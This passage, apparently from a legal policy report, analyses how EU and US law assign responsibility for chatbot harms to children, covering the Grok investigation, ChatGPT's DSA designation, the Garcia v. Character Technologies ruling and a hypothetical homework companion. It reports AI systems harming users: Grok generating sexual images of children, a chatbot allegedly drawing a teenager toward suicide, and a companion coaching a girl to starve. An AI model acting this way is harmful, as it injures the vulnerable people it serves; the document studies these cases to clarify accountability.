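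The risks still have to be systemic, but on a service with 45 million users, even a group that makes up 0.1% of them contains 45,000 people. The homework company might have 20,000 users, all of them children, and still be far below the threshold, because the threshold doesn't take users' vulnerability into account.

The duty to assess a feature before launch has a weakness, because the company itself decides whether the feature is likely to have a critical impact. If it concludes that a critical impact is unlikely, it writes no special assessment, and the Commission may hear of the feature only when something goes wrong. The duty to consult a regulator about a DPIA has the same weakness.

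The Commission has acted against poor risk assessments in other cases. In May 2026 it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to assess the systemic risks of illegal products. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), it took the preliminary view that Meta had not properly assessed the likelihood or severity of the risk from scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, or looked closely enough at specific tactics such as AI-generated impersonations of public figures. By that standard, a paragraph on "risks to minors" would not be enough, and a platform should examine particular ways in which a chatbot can fail particular people.

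The Commission has also begun to apply the rules to harms that stem more from design than from illegal content. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it objected to a "rabbit hole effect" caused by TikTok's recommendations. A chatbot that keeps a depressed teenager talking about the same dark subject for hours could raise a similar concern, though the Commission has not yet brought such a case.

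### Grok on X

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people, including children, in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), citing the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that users generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse on X.

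On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X, which it announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*. It is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the systemic risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to physical and mental well-being. It is also investigating whether X wrote a risk assessment specifically for those functions and sent it to the Commission before launching them. The Commission said the risks "seem to have materialised".

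These failures, if proven, would infringe Articles 34(1) and (2), 35(1) and 42(2), according to Advanced Television's *EC probes Grok, X*. The Commission also extended an investigation from December 2023 to cover X's plan to let a Grok-based system choose which posts people see. Grok could then affect users who never talk to it.

The DSA requires X to publish its risk assessments. Vergnolle examined X's three annual reports and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. In one report, X described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but concluded that its controls were managing the risk, and classed the spread of such material as a "low risk item".

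X might defend the omission by arguing that Grok is a separate service from the social network. Grok comes in three variants, and its developer, formerly xAI, is legally distinct from X, although Elon Musk controls both. Vergnolle concluded from corporate law and the technical links between Grok and X that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. In either case, X should have included it.

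Her conclusion about the built-in version seems right. Users could summon Grok and spread its images without leaving X, so it is hard to see how "related systems" could exclude it. But the detailed study behind her article has not yet been published, and the Commission still has to decide where a related system ends. She wants the Commission to use this case to make clear that platforms cannot leave integrated services out of their assessments at will. Otherwise a platform could move its riskiest feature to a sister company and keep it out of the yearly report.

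Vergnolle also found that X interpreted "protection of minors" narrowly, writing mostly about age checks and minors' access to the platform. The children in the altered photographs could be harmed without having accounts, so neither an age check nor a test of how Grok answers young users would have helped them. Article 34 covers negative effects on minors in general, so an assessment has to consider people who never use the product but whom its users can harm.

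Citing internal documents, she reports that the Grok team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year, according to an outside estimate. These figures are second-hand, and other staff may also have worked on safety, but they make X's confidence in its controls look less justified.

### The state of the Grok case in December 2026

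The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026. The DSA sets no deadline for such cases. In the Temu case, the Commission took nine months from opening proceedings to announce preliminary findings, and another ten to impose the fine. At that pace, X would have received preliminary findings in October 2026 and would receive a decision in August 2027. But in the Meta case, the findings came more than two and a half years after the investigation opened, so a wait of over ten months is not unusual.

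Once the Commission issues preliminary findings, X will be able to inspect the file and reply in writing before any final decision. The Commission could then find a breach and impose a fine. X could challenge the decision in court, as it has done in another case.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over matters unrelated to Grok, including X's blue checkmarks, which regulators considered deceptive. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "a solid case". MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission had approved X's plan to comply with EU rules in July. The plan presumably concerns the breaches in the December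 decision, since the Commission has not yet found any breach over Grok.

The AI Act now bans systems that make such images without adequate safeguards, which gives authorities a second way to deal with Grok. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or should have enforced the one it had. The AI Act's ban binds the provider of the system wherever people use it, while Article 34 binds only the very large service that includes it. But Article 34 already required X to look for this kind of harm before launch, and a competent assessment would very probably have found it, since many people would think to check whether an image tool with few limits can undress people.

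### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

The Commission brought ChatGPT, which is not part of a social network, under the Act's strictest duties by designating it as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. It was the first AI assistant in that category, which had contained only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing.

The designation is based on OpenAI's own count of 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold. PPC Land notes that the Commission publishes such figures without endorsing the method behind them. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, the count includes only people who use ChatGPT's search function, not those who only chat.

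Before the designation, lawyers disagreed about whether ChatGPT was a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it was. The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people enter queries and returns results "in any format", so an answer in sentences can count as much as a list of links. When the Commission fined X in December 2025, it had also looked at what a company does rather than at formal labels. If people ask ChatGPT what they used to ask Google, leaving it out would exempt a growing share of searches from the rules.

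The main objection to applying the DSA to ChatGPT is that ChatGPT writes its answers itself, while the DSA covers intermediaries that handle other people's information. Verfassungsblog responds that ChatGPT stores feedback from its users, which makes it a hosting service and therefore an intermediary. This is probably the weakest step in the argument, because almost any app with user accounts stores something its users provide. The comparison to a search engine is more convincing, because ChatGPT finds websites and presents what they contain. But this comparison only applies when ChatGPT searches the web, and it can answer many questions without searching.

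Critics also worry about the cost. Verfassungsblog cites estimates for a single large platform that range from $150 million (from a research centre linked to the technology industry) to €260 million a year (from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung). These costs might deter new competitors, although a company does not have to pay them until it has 45 million users in the EU.

The Commission has for now classified ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that can respond to prompts in several ways, including by searching the web. No court has ruled on the classification. OpenAI does not seem to be resisting it. A spokesperson said the company was preparing to meet the extra requirements, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*.

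Reports differ on when those requirements start. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gave the end of November, while The Irish Times and PPC Land gave the end of December. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, gives the services four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", which fits the end of December but not the end of November. OpenAI therefore did not yet have to carry out a systemic risk assessment for ChatGPT in early December 2026. It had launched ChatGPT for Teens 13 days before the designation, so Article 34 did not require it to assess that product before launching it.

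### How much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover

OpenAI could interpret its duties as limited to search. It would then assess whether ChatGPT leads teenagers to websites that promote self-harm, but not what ChatGPT replies to a 15-year-old who tells it that nobody likes her, because she is probably not searching the web.

Vermeulen and Lemoine think the designation decision does not separate ChatGPT's functions, and they see a case for treating the chat function as a related system under Article 34. A possible obstacle they point to is that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking component and not for its messaging service, so OpenAI might argue that only part of ChatGPT is very large. The same problem could affect Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, which people use much like a messaging contact.

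The broad reading is more convincing for ChatGPT. Search and chat share one text box, one model and one conversation, and ChatGPT can switch between them from one message to the next. A teenager's private messages on Snapchat, by contrast, have little to do with the videos that strangers publish there. The European Commission announced that it would have powers to investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and, "where applicable", any related system, which leaves it room to decide later whether a related system is covered.

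The answer will also affect OpenAI's duties under the AI Act. According to one of that Act's recitals, when a general model is part of a very large platform or search engine, authorities should presume that the company has met the corresponding AI Act duties through its DSA risk management, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. If OpenAI interpreted its DSA duties narrowly and relied on this presumption, it might not examine the 15-year-old's conversation closely under either law. The law firm Burges Salmon warns in *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* that the duties under the two laws do not match exactly.

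It is also unclear when OpenAI must do an extra assessment between the yearly ones. The law firm Slaughter and May expects this to be harder for AI companies than for older online services, because AI companies update their models so often. A new model may change every answer without adding anything users would recognise as a feature. It may also make some answers worse, as GPT-5.6 Sol's lower score on self-harm suggests. If an update like that doesn't count as a new "functionality", OpenAI could wait until the next yearly assessment to assess it, and may have replaced the model again by then.

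Outside researchers may be able to fill some of these gaps. Under Article 40, researchers vetted by the authorities can request data from very large services to study systemic risks, and other researchers can request data that is publicly accessible on the service. A university could use this right to study how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis who write in Polish. The route is new and may be slow. In Germany, applicants had withdrawn six of the eight requests the national authority received by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land.

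### Whether Article 28 applies to ChatGPT

Article 28 of the DSA applies to online platforms, but the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, which the DSA defines separately. When it announced the designation, the Commission wrote that Roblox, Reddit and ChatGPT were already subject to the general obligations for platforms and search engines "respectively". On its plain wording, Article 28 therefore does not apply to ChatGPT, and neither do the recommendations that interpret it for built-in chatbots.

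Some sources suggest that Article 28 can apply to search engines. PPC Land lists the article's ban on profiled advertising to minors among the rules that matter for all three services. The guidelines also allow very large search engines to review risks to minors as part of their Article 34 assessment, which implies that some of them could owe such a review. A search engine might also have a part that counts as a platform. If ChatGPT's users can publish something for anyone to see, OpenAI might owe the Article 28 duties for that part, unless it is a minor and purely ancillary feature.

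The protection of minors in ChatGPT conversations will probably depend on Articles 34 and 35. OpenAI must assess negative effects on minors and take effective measures, but it has more freedom to choose them. Under the Commission's guidelines, a discussion forum with 60 employees and a small chatbot should let teenagers opt out of the chatbot and keep a warning easy to reach throughout the conversation. No rule that specific applies to ChatGPT, which has far more young users. The Commission could still use its guidelines to judge whether OpenAI's measures are effective, and OpenAI would find it hard to argue that children need less protection from a chatbot that isn't part of a forum.

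### Products built on the API, the homework companion and toys

The DSA's treatment of a chatbot varies a great deal with the product around it.

| Product | Article 28 | Articles 34 and 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok inside X | Yes, as part of X | Yes, in the Commission's view |
| ChatGPT | Probably not | Yes, by January 2027, though the coverage of ordinary chat is unsettled |
| Homework companion | No | No |
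| Homework companion with a public forum | Yes, once the company is no longer small | No, unless it reaches 45 million users |
| Talking toy | No | No, but very large online shops have duties about illegal toys |

The Commission designated ChatGPT, not OpenAI's models or its API. The homework companion is another company's service, even if it uses the same model, so OpenAI does not have to include the companion's pupils in its assessment of ChatGPT.

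Those pupils might still benefit indirectly. If OpenAI finds that its model responds badly to distressed teenagers and retrains it, every product that uses the new version may improve. If OpenAI instead changes ChatGPT's system prompt or adds a filter, the companion stays the same. Article 35 requires measures that work for the designated service, and changing the prompt is cheaper and quicker than retraining the model.

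The homework company could also learn something from OpenAI's published assessment, which would be free and already examined by independent auditors. But very large services have until three months after receiving the auditors' report to publish their assessments, so the first one for ChatGPT might not appear until early 2028. It would also describe a product with OpenAI's own protections for minors.

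The companion is not an online platform, because a pupil's messages go to the company and no other member of the public sees them. The service becomes a platform if the company adds a forum where anyone can read the pupils' solutions, unless the forum is only a minor and ancillary feature. Article 28 then applies once the company is too large for the small-firm exemption. The company would have to review the risks of the built-in chatbot as well as those of the forum, so the review would also protect pupils who never open the forum. A companion app on which users publish characters for strangers to talk to would probably also be a platform, because it makes users' content public.

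Adding web search could make the companion a search engine under the Act. Burges Salmon interprets the ChatGPT designation to mean that classification depends on a service's function rather than its name, and advises providers of other assistants that search the web to take note. A company with 20,000 pupils would then have some general obligations but no duty to assess risks to minors, because Article 28 does not cover search engines and Article 34 applies only to services with at least 45 million users.

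A talking toy fits the Act's definitions even less well. FoloToy's bear Kumma spoke to one child at a time and published nothing, so the DSA required no assessment from its maker. The online marketplaces that sell such toys, however, are platforms. The Commission has fined Temu and, in July 2026, fined AliExpress €550 million for doing too little to prevent the sale of illegal products. A very large marketplace therefore has good reason to check whether the AI toys on its site comply with EU safety law. It would probably look for missing documents, false safety marks and recalled models, but it has no obvious duty to test what the toys tell children about dangers such as matches.

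## Liability when a user is harmed: US courts and EU product law

Regulators enforce most of the duties described so far, and most of those duties apply before anyone is hurt. When a product injures someone, that person or their family can also sue. A court then decides who pays, even if neither the product's maker nor the model's developer assessed the risk to users like that person.

### The facts alleged in Garcia

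The most discussed US case is about Character.AI, an app in which people chat with invented characters. Until August 2024, it was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over. Sewell Setzer III downloaded it in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly with chatbots that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*, and those conversations became romantic and sexual. He also talked with a chatbot presented as a licensed therapist. His parents saw him withdraw from family and school and took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024.

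His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, and the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on that request on 21 May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). At that stage a judge must treat the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, so the order contains no findings about what happened.

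The founders of Character Technologies developed a language model called LaMDA while they were engineers at Google. In 2021 Google refused to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the founders left and started their company. Google later supplied the company with cloud computing, and in August 2024 it paid $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to the company's model and brought the founders back. Character Technologies ran its own model, so Google did not sell it API access as OpenAI does to a toymaker.

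### Whether a chatbot is a product

Under US product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, not a product. Older cases gave this argument some support, because US courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. For example, a court rejected a product liability claim from a mother who alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son.

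Garcia had complained about both what the app's characters said and how the app was designed. She alleged that it did not confirm users' ages, that it gave them no way to exclude indecent content or report problems, and that its characters imitated human mannerisms. The judge held that the app was a product for claims based on design defects like these, but not for claims based on the ideas or expressions in it. She relied partly on a Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver had sued over the design of the company's app.

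The distinction between design and content is hard to apply to a language model, whose design consists largely of tendencies to write certain things. The judge counted the characters' use of "Uhm" to seem nervous as design, even though it is text. Her reasoning suggests that a pattern across thousands of conversations is design, while a single cruel sentence may be content. If a homework companion harmed a pupil in Florida, the family would therefore have a stronger claim over the missing distress filter than over the companion's worst answer.

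The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output as speech that users have a right to receive. At this stage, the judge was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. Future defendants can still make the argument, and if a higher court accepts it, many claims of this kind could fail.

### Whether Google could be liable as a component maker

The judge set out two ways a component's maker can be liable for harm caused by someone else's finished product. In the first, the component itself is defective and causes the harm. In the second, the maker substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, and this integration makes the product defective and causes the harm.

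The judge allowed the claim against Google to proceed because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing hardware. Supplying similar technology available to anyone would not have been enough. The alleged defect was the model's humanlike manner, which allegedly led a 14-year-old to read too much into its text.

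She also let Garcia pursue Google for aiding and abetting. This claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, not just that a company should have known. It also requires substantial assistance, which excludes generic, routine business services. Google's employees had researched the dangers of its models, and Google had allegedly tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs.

An ordinary developer is in a different position from Google on each point.

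| Claim | Google, as alleged | A developer that sells standard API access |
|---|---|---|
| It supplied a component | Disputed | Hard to deny, since its model writes every answer |
| The component was defective | The model's humanlike manner | The family would have to identify a defect in the model itself |
| It substantially participated in integration | Technology and essential hardware | Probably not, if the customer just signed up online |
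| It knew and gave substantial help | Internal research and tailored services | Only if it knew about the product and did more than provide a routine service |

On the third point, the judge contrasted Google with a supplier that had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. An earlier court had held that this joint design work was not substantial participation, since most components are designed to work inside a finished product. A developer that asks a toymaker for an email address and a credit card number has done far less than the seat supplier. Claims against API developers will therefore probably depend on whether the model itself was defective.

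The requirement of actual knowledge favors developers that learn little about their customers. If a developer never finds out that its customer makes toys, a parent will struggle to prove that the developer knowingly helped sell a dangerous one. That protection is much weaker once a group like PIRG has published its findings. If OpenAI had kept supplying FoloToy after the report on the Kumma bear, it could hardly have claimed that it didn't know about the danger.

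### How the case ended

The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, before any jury had decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The agreement included the founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

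The ruling is a trial judge's view that the claims were good enough to proceed. Other courts may follow it but do not have to, and no appeal court reviewed it. Garcia's lawyer Matt Bergman called it "historic" that Google could be liable as a component maker, while Google said it had not created, designed or managed any component of the app (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, the judge comes across as "flummoxed" by tragic facts and new technology.

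That criticism has some force on the speech question, which the judge postponed. It is weaker on component liability, where she applied existing Florida law to the allegations. But a plaintiff suing an ordinary API developer could not allege, as this one did, that founders left with a technology and came back three years later.

### Suits over another company's product

As of early December 2026, no US court seems to have decided whether a developer is liable when a customer's product built on its API injures someone. The closest case is a proposed class action in California against xAI, the developer of Grok. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March 2026 over sexual images generated from ordinary photographs of them. They allege that the person who made the images used another company's app, that the app relied on Grok, and that xAI's servers produced the images.

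This argument bases liability on the developer's role in running the model through its API. A developer that sells access to its model carries out every request on machines it controls, whereas a company that supplies a car seat has no part in the later accident. If the court accepts the argument, the developer could be liable for its own act without being treated as a component maker.

Two more plaintiffs, from Wyoming and Wisconsin, joined in July, and the suit now also names Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion (WHYY, *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*). Stability AI publishes model weights, so it may never have handled the images. The claim against it, according to the plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, is that it trained its models on abuse material and released them without adequate safeguards, which allowed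 other companies to build "nudify" apps on them.

A victory for the plaintiffs would be important but narrow, because sexual images of children are illegal no matter who asks for them. If a bad answer harmed an unhappy 12-year-old, a developer could still argue that only the integrator knew her age.

### Suits over a developer's own chatbot

Most lawsuits against developers are about products they run themselves. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, some of them to parents, and collected children's data without proper consent. They say the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ were part of a façade of safety. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts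 will consider many of the same claims in parallel.

In these cases OpenAI also makes the product, so it has no integrator to blame. The official actions over My AI also had one obvious target, Snap, which was the integrator.

Some rulings in the ChatGPT cases would still help people harmed by other companies' products. If courts decide that a chatbot is a product, the ruling should also cover a talking toy bear. A finding that OpenAI misled parents would help less, because the bear's buyer may have read only the toymaker's box. If the box says "powered by ChatGPT", the buyer could have an argument against the toymaker.

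Developers are likely to argue what OpenAI argued in another case, in which a woman sued it over ChatGPT's alleged encouragement of the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI said that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A developer could argue more strongly that it could not have known a user's plans if the user was on a product built through its API, since it knows less about that product's users than about its own.

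In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the common defence that users can check the answers themselves, as Schneier (2026) explains in *AI and Liability*. The court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business activities. The same reasoning could make an integrator liable for its chatbot's answers, because it chose to offer them to its customers. It would not necessarily make the developer of the underlying model liable.

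### Whom state chatbot laws bind

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. These are AI systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The law excludes bots used only for customer service and similar business purposes, as well as most video game characters and simple voice assistants.

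Its duties fall on the "operator", defined as a person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. For a toy bear or My AI, that is most naturally the integrator, because the developer only makes a model available to the integrator. A plaintiff could argue that the developer reaches the user indirectly, but the definition does not mention model developers or suppliers. A developer that offers its own companion directly to the public is the operator.

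An operator must maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. The homework company would know its pupils' ages from their birth years. The operator of a general companion app that never asks users their age could try to argue that it does not know which of them are minors.

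People injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, lawyers' fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The per-violation amount helps families whose losses are hard to measure in money. But the law does not require operators to test how their chatbots answer children, so a company with a published protocol might comply even if its model is poor.

It is also uncertain whether the homework companion would count as a companion chatbot. A tool that explains fractions and forgets each conversation probably would not, but one that has a name and a cheerful personality and remembers a user's quarrel with a friend last week might, even if the company calls it a tutor.

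New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also binds operators, meaning those who operate or provide a companion for a user. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and families cannot sue under it themselves.

California's Assembly Bill 316, also in force since January 2026, applies more directly to developers. It bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither the developer nor the homework company could use that defense, but each could still argue that the other was at fault.

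In September 2026, a federal judge refused xAI's request to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, finding that the balance of interests weighed heavily in the state's favour (Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). A bipartisan group of US senators has proposed civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses them (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

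### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

In the EU, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 settles several questions that the Florida judge worked out from old cases. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Earlier products remain under the old rules, under which it was disputed whether software counted as a product. It may be unclear which rules apply to an online service that launched in November 2026 and changes every month.

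Liability under the directive is strict. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A company therefore cannot avoid liability by showing that it had no reason to consider 12-year-olds.

**Software.** The definition of a product expressly includes software, and a recital adds that this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud. The recital also treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker developed or supplied it outside any commercial activity. A toymaker that builds such software into a toy is still liable for the toy.

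The same recital excludes information from the concept of a product. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), a reader was injured after following a newspaper column that said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Defendants will probably compare a chatbot's answers to that column. The comparison seems weak, because the newspaper only carried text that a person had written, while a chatbot's software generates its answers. Still, no EU court has decided this question, which resembles the distinction between content and design in *Garcia*.

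**Damage.** The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised harm to psychological health, along with some damage to property and data. It does not cover discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss on their own. If a farmer poisons himself because a support line gave him wrong advice about pesticides in a poorly tested language, he may have a claim. He has no claim under the directive if he loses only his commercial crop, because it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes.

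A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider, among other things, the product's reasonably foreseeable use and "the specific needs of the group of users" for whom it is intended. An answer that is safe for an adult can therefore make a children's product defective. Foreseeable use includes the misuse expected of children, and a warning alone does not make an unsafe product safe.

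The intended group is harder to identify for a model that can serve almost anyone. Google could argue that it never intended the Gemini API for children, since its terms forbid products made for them. OpenAI and Anthropic allow such products, so they would find that harder to argue. The reference to foreseeable use should limit how much a ban protects the developer, especially if the developer does not enforce it.

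The manufacturer of a finished product is liable for defects in the components it builds in. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective. Components can be intangible and include digital services that a product needs to function. This very probably covers a model reached through an API.

The component's maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect in the finished product is attributable to the product's design or to instructions from the product's manufacturer. A developer will want to show that the integrator's system prompt or failure to add a filter caused the defect.

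Under EU product law, once an injured person has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant does not comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

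A further presumption is meant for complicated products. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, mainly because of technical complexity, the claimant only has to show that a defect, the causal link, or both are likely, and the defendant can then try to rebut the presumption. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI works to show that proof is too difficult.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made fault-based claims under national law easier to prove, for example by letting courts presume that a company's breach of duty caused an AI system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People whose claims fall outside the product directive, such as a pupil who faced discrimination from a grading tool, must rely on other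 laws and any help with proof that those laws provide.

### A claim against the homework company

Suppose the homework company launches its companion in January 2027. In March, between two exercises, a 12-year-old tells it she wants to be thinner before a school trip. It suggests a severe diet and, over the next few weeks, praises her when she reports eating less. She collapses at school, and doctors diagnose an eating disorder.

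Her family would probably sue the homework company first. As the companion's manufacturer, it is liable even if the fault lies entirely in the model. The family has medical evidence of a recognised injury and can show the conversations. A product for 11- to 14-year-olds that coaches one of them to starve herself lacks the safety anyone would expect of it.

The company could reply that the answers were information, that she would have become ill anyway, or that nobody could have discovered the defect. The last defence depends on the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, not on what this company knew. It would very likely fail, since a few test conversations about dieting could have revealed the problem. The causation argument is stronger because eating disorders have many causes. But if the court finds the companion defective and the harm is typical of that defect, it must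 presume that the defect caused the harm, and the company then has to produce evidence that it didn't.

The family could also sue the developer as the maker of a defective component, which would matter if the homework company had little money. If the developer is based outside the EU, the family may be able to sue its importer or authorised representative instead. The developer would probably argue that its model is safe in a properly designed product. It might point to its usage policy, to good results in its own chatbot, and to a system prompt in which the homework company never mentioned the pupils' ages.

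If that description of the system prompt is right, the defence is strong. It is much weaker if the company told the model that its users were 11 to 14 and instructed it never to give diet advice, because the finished product's design then included the obvious safeguard and the model ignored it. The family could also cite the developer's own publications, such as the eating disorders result if the model were GPT-5.6 Sol. That result was the lowest of OpenAI's under-18 scores for the model, and however hard the test was, it would show that OpenAI knew of the weakness.

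The best evidence would come from rerunning the girl's conversation with the original model and system prompt, and then with a better prompt. If the better prompt removes the bad advice, the companion's design was probably to blame. But the developer may have retired that version of the model before the trial. The logs may also be gone, and a court can only order companies to disclose evidence they have. If a homework company deletes messages early to protect its pupils' privacy, a pupil who later sues may have no record of the conversation unless the family kept a copy.

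If the company's own safety tests showed that the model often ignored clear instructions about dieting, the records would support a claim against the developer, which could help the company. But they would also show that the company sold the companion after seeing those failures. That knowledge would not affect its strict liability under the directive, but it could matter under national negligence rules and when the two companies divide the cost.

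If the school supplied the companion, the family could also consider suing the school. Because the school is not the manufacturer, the family would normally have to show under national law that it was careless, for example that a teacher saw the conversations and did nothing. Even if the school was careless, that would not reduce what the homework company owes the girl.

The pupil who typed that she was stupid and received a cheerful hint about fractions has a far weaker claim. She may have been hurt, but the directive counts psychological harm as damage only if it is a recognised injury. If doctors later diagnosed depression, her family would have to show that a single missed message had probably contributed to it, and most families in that position would not sue.

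### How the cost moves between the companies

If the homework company and the developer are both liable, each owes the girl the full amount. The family can collect all of it from whichever company is easier to reach, but only once. The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law.

Contracts often change this second step. In an indemnity clause, one company promises to cover another's losses if a third party sues. In the November 2023 version of OpenAI's *Business Terms*, for example, customers promised to indemnify OpenAI against claims related to their applications. OpenAI promised to indemnify customers against claims that its services infringed intellectual property, but not against injury claims. The terms also limited most of OpenAI's liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months.

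Suppose a court awards the girl €600,000 and would split the cost equally between the developer and the homework company if they had no contract. The homework company has paid the developer €40,000 in the past year.

| Who pays the family | Situation between the companies | Developer's final cost | Homework company's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework company | No relevant clause | €300,000 | €300,000 |
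| Homework company | Developer's liability capped at one year's fees | €40,000 | €560,000 |
| Developer | Homework company must indemnify it in full | €0 | €600,000 |
| Developer | Same indemnity, but the homework company has no money left | €600,000 | €0 |

These figures apply only if the clauses are valid and cover this kind of claim. National courts may refuse to enforce an unfair term, or may read a cap as not applying to contribution claims between two liable companies.

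None of these clauses binds the girl, because the directive forbids companies to limit or exclude their liability to an injured person by contract. The homework company cannot make parents waive the claim when they subscribe, and the developer cannot refuse to pay them on the grounds that its customer promised to. A developer with many small customers therefore has most reason to worry about the last row of the table. It can protect itself by requiring those customers to carry insurance. An insurer might then ask the homework company whether its product is for children, which most developers did not ask PIRG at sign-up.

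The directive's one special rule for small software suppliers lets a manufacturer agree by contract not to seek a contribution from a micro or small enterprise whose defective software it built into its product. This could help a start-up that sells a distress filter to the homework company. The rule was not written for the largest developers, which usually set the contract terms themselves.

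## Arguments for placing the duty on the developer, the integrator or both

Under the EU's product liability rules, a girl harmed by the homework companion can collect compensation from either company. But she would have been better off if someone had tested the companion on questions about dieting before she used it. People disagree about whether the law should require the developer, the integrator or both to run that test.

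### The least-cost avoider

Much of the disagreement depends on an idea from the economics of accident law. According to Schäfer and Schönenberger's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1998), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that, apart from doing justice, this law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. The duty should then fall on the "least-cost avoider", whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* gives the example of a steam train that sets a farmer's crops on fire. If the cheapest remedy is for the farmer to plant clover, which burns less easily, it might be sensible to leave most of the cost of fires with the farmer.

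With a general model, it is often hard to tell who the least-cost avoider is. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) discusses a hypothetical AI system that gives a user plausible but false medical information. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company that deployed it could have added warnings, and the user could have checked the answer. Reasonable people will disagree about which precaution would have cost the least.

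Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, asked who is in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and then act on the result. For the homework companion, one company may be best placed to make that comparison and another to act on it. The homework company knows that its users are 12, but only the developer can retrain the model.

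### The case for the integrator

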